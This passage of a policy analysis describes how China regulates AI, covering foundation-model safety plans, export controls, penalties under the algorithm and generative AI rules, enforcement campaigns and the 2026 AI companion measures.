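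A year later, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group still saw only "modest requirements" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their services. She was writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about the July 2026 World AI Conference, where Xi Jinping gave the main speech. She said Chinese officials had seen the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while the country's models lagged. Now that those models were approaching the frontier, Xi was giving risk more prominence and calling for an early warning system. Lu was unsure whether action would follow.

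In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China forecast more firmly that there would be more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies could release. In a fuller version of her comment, published by Trivium China, she mentions possible controls on new open-source models and on the distribution of their weights. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had spoken of "loss of control" over AI, apparently for the first time. But she could not say whether the reported plans to restrict open models came from fear of such accidents or of leaking technology.

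The government has moved in the direction Schaefer predicted, though mostly through plans and guidance so far. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that work on a state-led safety benchmark for large models began shortly before the conference. In September, a national standards committee issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The previous version was not legally binding.

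In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, says the controls would cover transferring a model abroad or running it on foreign servers, but not using it abroad through an app or API. Days later, a state media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. These controls could become the stricter release rule that Schaefer expected, although they govern where the technology goes and do not require testing for dangerous capabilities.

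China is preparing safety standards that cover development as well as deployment, with no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. For now, outsiders can see little of the testing that Chinese companies do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the developers had published safety results for 31 of these models, and had done so at or before launch for nine. They may have tested other models without publishing the results.

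## What happens when a provider does not comply

### Fines

The fines for breaking the recommendation provisions are small. The August 2021 draft set a maximum of 30,000 yuan, then about $4,600. In DigiChina's forum on the draft, Creemers said that since 1996 Chinese law had barred ministries from imposing more than this for business-related violations of their own rules. Only laws and State Council regulations could set higher fines. He expected the limit to rise soon because China had recently revised its Administrative Punishment Law. Article 31 of the final text, issued four months later, allows higher fines, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

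Under Article 31, as Toner and colleagues translate it, a regulator ordinarily has to issue a warning or a public criticism and set a deadline for correcting the problem before it can impose a fine. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator imposes the fine and temporarily suspends "information updates" on the service. For a video app or a news feed, a few days without new content would probably cost far more than 100,000 yuan. This procedure applies to the duties to file an algorithm, publish how it works and offer an off-switch, and to the ban on addictive models. A company that files false information faces similar penalties under Article 33 and loses its filing.

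Article 32 covers the duties towards minors, older users and workers, the ban on unreasonable price differences, and several duties on content and security assessments, but it sets no penalties of its own. Regulators have to punish violations under other laws and rules, which can mean a heavier penalty. Unreasonable algorithmic pricing, for instance, also violates the Personal Information Protection Law. But if no other legislation covers what a platform did, the regulator cannot impose a fine. That could be a problem for delivery riders whose arrangements with a platform fall outside ordinary labour law.

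The Interim Measures set no fines either. Article 21 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law and other legislation. If none of those laws applies, regulators can warn the provider, order corrections and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

Creemers told Schoenmakers in September 2021 that 30,000 yuan was "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba. He also pointed to a possible loophole, which was that the CAC could charge the fine for each infraction. If a violation affected 10 million customers and each counted separately, the total would be:

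30,000 yuan × 10,000,000 = 300 billion yuan

That was about $46 billion at the time. With the final maximum of 100,000 yuan, the same method would give a fine of 1 trillion yuan. Article 31 doesn't specify how to count violations, but its wording fits this method poorly. In most cases the fine is for refusing to correct a problem, and a provider refuses an order once, however many customers the problem affects. No regulator appears to have tried the method.

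### Light rules as a warning

Creemers argued that the Chinese government often starts with ministerial rules that carry low penalties, which warn companies to change their practices. Later it moves the same duties into legislation, where the penalties can be "huge", as it did with data protection. He expected the algorithm rules, with their small fines, to follow the same course "in the not-too-distant future", perhaps through a revision of the consumer protection law.

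The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is a partial test of his forecast. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) sets out the old and new maximum fines for operators that fail to meet their cybersecurity duties:

| Operator | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | 1 million yuan | 10 million yuan, for especially grave consequences |
| Other networks | 100,000 yuan | 2 million yuan, for grave consequences such as a large data leak |

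The legislature raised these fines to sums that companies would notice, but they punish security failures such as data leaks, not violations such as hiding the switch that turns off recommendations. The law's new Article 20, its first on AI, mainly commits the state to supporting research, algorithms, training data and computing power. National Law Review (2025) describes the AI provisions as "principle-based", with general language on ethics, risk monitoring and oversight. The amendment did not turn the duties on recommendations, pricing or chatbots into law.

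A general AI law could do so, but China does not have one. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a draft. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported that the project had stalled by October 2025, and interpreted the new clause as a move from a single law towards a more flexible framework.

The government has since sounded more committed. In its 2025 legislative plan it promised only to "promote" work on AI legislation, but in the 2026 plan it promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation", the South China Morning Post reported in May. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) adds that the plan includes a revision of the rules on internet information services, which could also raise the legal rank of the algorithm duties. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at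 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, again promised faster work on a comprehensive law. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, noted the next day that China still had no national AI law.

Agencies have continued to issue lower-level rules. In December 2025 the planning agency, the market regulator and the CAC jointly issued rules on platform pricing that ban price discrimination. The 2026 measures on AI companions carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, the same range as Article 31, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

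Creemers was therefore too optimistic about the timing, though he may still be right about the direction. His own example, data protection, took a long time. Webster recalled in the introduction to an August 2023 DigiChina forum on an AI law proposed by scholars that a team had drafted a privacy law at a government office's request in 2005. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021 and contained little of that draft.

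### Doubts about enforcement

Even large fines would have little effect if regulators could not detect violations. In the April 2023 DigiChina forum, Triolo wrote that it was unclear whether regulators could monitor and evaluate AI algorithms, and that the Party-supervised officials who had traditionally controlled online content might lack the technical knowledge to do so. He expected the generative AI rules to serve at first mainly as a deterrent, pushing the more than 20 Chinese organisations then developing models to police themselves.

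Meinhardt was also unsure how strictly regulators could enforce the draft, because its demands were vague. But she thought the rules would give the authorities "a powerful lever" for shutting down a service as soon as they discovered a privacy violation. The vague wording arguably increases that power, because a company cannot easily show that it has complied if it cannot tell exactly what the rules require.

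Hunter Dorwart, then a lawyer at Bird & Bird, was one of two contributors to the August 2023 forum who based their doubts on China's experience with privacy law. He pointed out that the Personal Information Protection Law already had provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals, but that to his knowledge no authority had enforced them. The law had been in force for almost two years and ranked above any of the CAC's algorithm rules, so higher rank does not by itself lead to enforcement.

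Mingli Shi was concerned about the number of agencies involved. She used the Chinese expression "nine dragons governing water", which describes several bodies claiming authority over the same subject. The privacy law made the CAC the coordinator, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and various sector regulators still divided the work among themselves. The recommendation provisions divide responsibility in much the same way. The scholars' proposal would have created a National AI Office to prevent this. Shi thought such an office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that the government would also have to limit the existing agencies' powers.

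Overlap between regulators can also lead to more enforcement. Creemers told Schoenmakers that when one ministry acts, the others do not want to be seen doing nothing, and that a new problem gives regulators a chance to gain prestige, staff and money. Both effects are plausible, because agencies competing for attention will probably favour popular targets and could easily leave a dull, shared duty unenforced.

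Webster was more positive when he spoke to Hendrix in August 2025. He said the rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI were "all kind of being enforced in various ways" and that the main companies were used to them. One method he described was the yearly Qinglang ("clean and bright") campaign, which in 2025 included a drive to make influencers label AI-generated posts. Another was to make platforms responsible for their users' compliance, so a company like Douyin has to detect unlabelled content itself.

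### What regulators have done

Figures from recent campaigns largely support Webster. They come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), Bird & Bird's *China TMT* newsletter on Chinese technology law, and Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026).

| Announced | Regulator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | CAC | Misuse of AI, including face and voice cloning and poor labelling | Acted against more than 3,500 AI products; removed over 960,000 items and nearly 3,700 accounts |
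| November 2025 | CAC | AI impersonation of public figures in live-stream marketing | Platforms removed over 8,700 items and acted against more than 11,000 accounts |
| November 2025 | CAC's Shanghai office | Misuse of generative AI | App stores removed 54 apps; the office penalised three websites |
| April 2026 | National Radio and Television Administration | AI-altered videos of classic dramas, historical themes and heroic figures | Platforms removed nearly 29,000 videos by 31 March |

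These totals do not measure how much illegal material remained online. Most of them count posts and accounts, so they are better evidence of how users were policed than of whether providers met their own duties. The figure of 3,500 products is more useful for judging providers, although it includes small programs that run inside other apps.

In the Shanghai campaign, officials did not punish five websites for first offences, such as skipping the required security assessment or offering to ghostwrite academic papers. They told the sites to remove the functions and helped them with filing. Officials also rechecked 26 generative AI sites that they had previously ordered to remove functions. Three had refused to correct their problems, and the office penalised them under the Interim Measures. These were the office's first penalties under the measures, which had been in force for more than two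 years.

The CAC acted faster on labelling, announcing action against a group of apps on 25 November 2025, less than three months after the detailed labelling measures took effect. Some apps had left visible or hidden labels off generated content, while others had failed to check whether content uploaded by users carried a hidden label. The CAC summoned the companies, set deadlines and had apps removed from app stores.

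Regulators can also have an app removed from app stores. Article 31 does not list this penalty, but for a company that depends on new users it can be much worse than the fine. Chinese regulators used it before any of these rules existed. Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, in April 2018 because it had spread inappropriate content. Shortly before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese store on official orders. Meinhardt was right that the authorities could shut services down, though most of the published cases concern labels, content or missing assessments, and few concern privacy.

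Triolo's doubts about capacity also hold up fairly well. An official can spot a missing label, a cloned celebrity or a website without a security assessment from outside the service. Judging whether a recommendation model gets people addicted requires much more technical work, and the campaign results show little sign of such work.

The chatbot addiction rules also suggest that regulators need specific duties to enforce. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, found that the Interim Measures called for combating AI addiction but gave no details, and that no enforcement followed. They contrast this with content control, where a standards body later explained exactly how companies should test training data and answers for illegal material.

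The 2026 measures on AI companions replaced that general call with more concrete duties, such as reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, describes how companies reacted. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service on 30 June, about two weeks before the measures took effect. Alibaba's Qianwen closed its own on 15 July, the day they took effect. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang.

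A fine of 100,000 yuan, or even 200,000, is too small to explain why companies of this size gave up popular features. The measures also allow regulators to suspend a service and summon a company's legal representative, and they require app stores to review companion apps. Companies may have decided that leaving the market was safer than working out what the rules meant by "sustained emotional interaction", which is still unclear. If so, Triolo was right to expect deterrence, and vague wording contributed to it.

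Compliance is weaker among the services that stayed open. Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification, and users could enter the mode for minors simply by identifying themselves as minors. The July shutdowns are better evidence that companies complied in advance than that China enforced the measures. Roeingh treats them as proof of enforcement, but he reports no penalty against any of the three.

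### Strict texts and lenient practice

Zhang attributes the uneven record to China's combination of strict information control and regulation that otherwise favours the industry. She argues that the Interim Measures gave the public little protection and mattered more as a signal. By weakening the draft, the government showed investors that it wanted AI companies to grow. It wanted this because it funds AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and because in 2023 it was trying to revive a weak economy.

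Zhang's argument depends on how much discretion officials have. Chinese regulators answer to superiors who judge their performance, so how strictly they enforce an ambiguous rule can change with what the leadership seems to want, even if the text stays the same. Zhang sees a pattern in this, which The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises as a relaxed phase, a sudden strict one and then another relaxed one. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, expanded with little interference until antitrust penalties began in 2020.

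Much of the record fits her account. Regulators have removed huge quantities of content, while the privacy law's provisions on automated decisions and the first chatbot addiction clause went unenforced for years. Shanghai has also been lenient towards first offenders. The companion measures fit less well, because they protect users and deprive large companies of popular products. But she was writing two years before they appeared, and the government may have had aims beyond consumer protection. Some observers connect the measures to official worries about China's falling birth rate.

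Webster described a similar trade-off in February 2026, in a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). He said regulators want to guide a technology they expect to transform the country, but have to consider whether enforcement "could undermine entrepreneurship and business vitality". This is consistent with his earlier view that the rules were being enforced, because officials can campaign against unlabelled videos at little cost to model developers, whereas suspending a leading chatbot would be expensive.

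It is hard to predict how long the lenient approach will last. In a July 2025 study, the Carnegie Endowment also found that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, in which the government tightens control when it feels confident about the economy and the country's technology and loosens it when it does not. By that account, regulators wrote the recommendation provisions during a crackdown and the Interim Measures while China was trying to catch up with American AI. After early 2025, confidence in the technology rose while the economy remained weak, so for the first time since 2017 one factor favored tighter control and the other favored looser control.

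Companies cannot rely on lenient treatment in the meantime. When Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese model developer, applied to list in Hong Kong, it told investors it had to comply with at least half a dozen sets of AI-related rules. It said it could not be certain regulators would always find it compliant, and warned that this "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".
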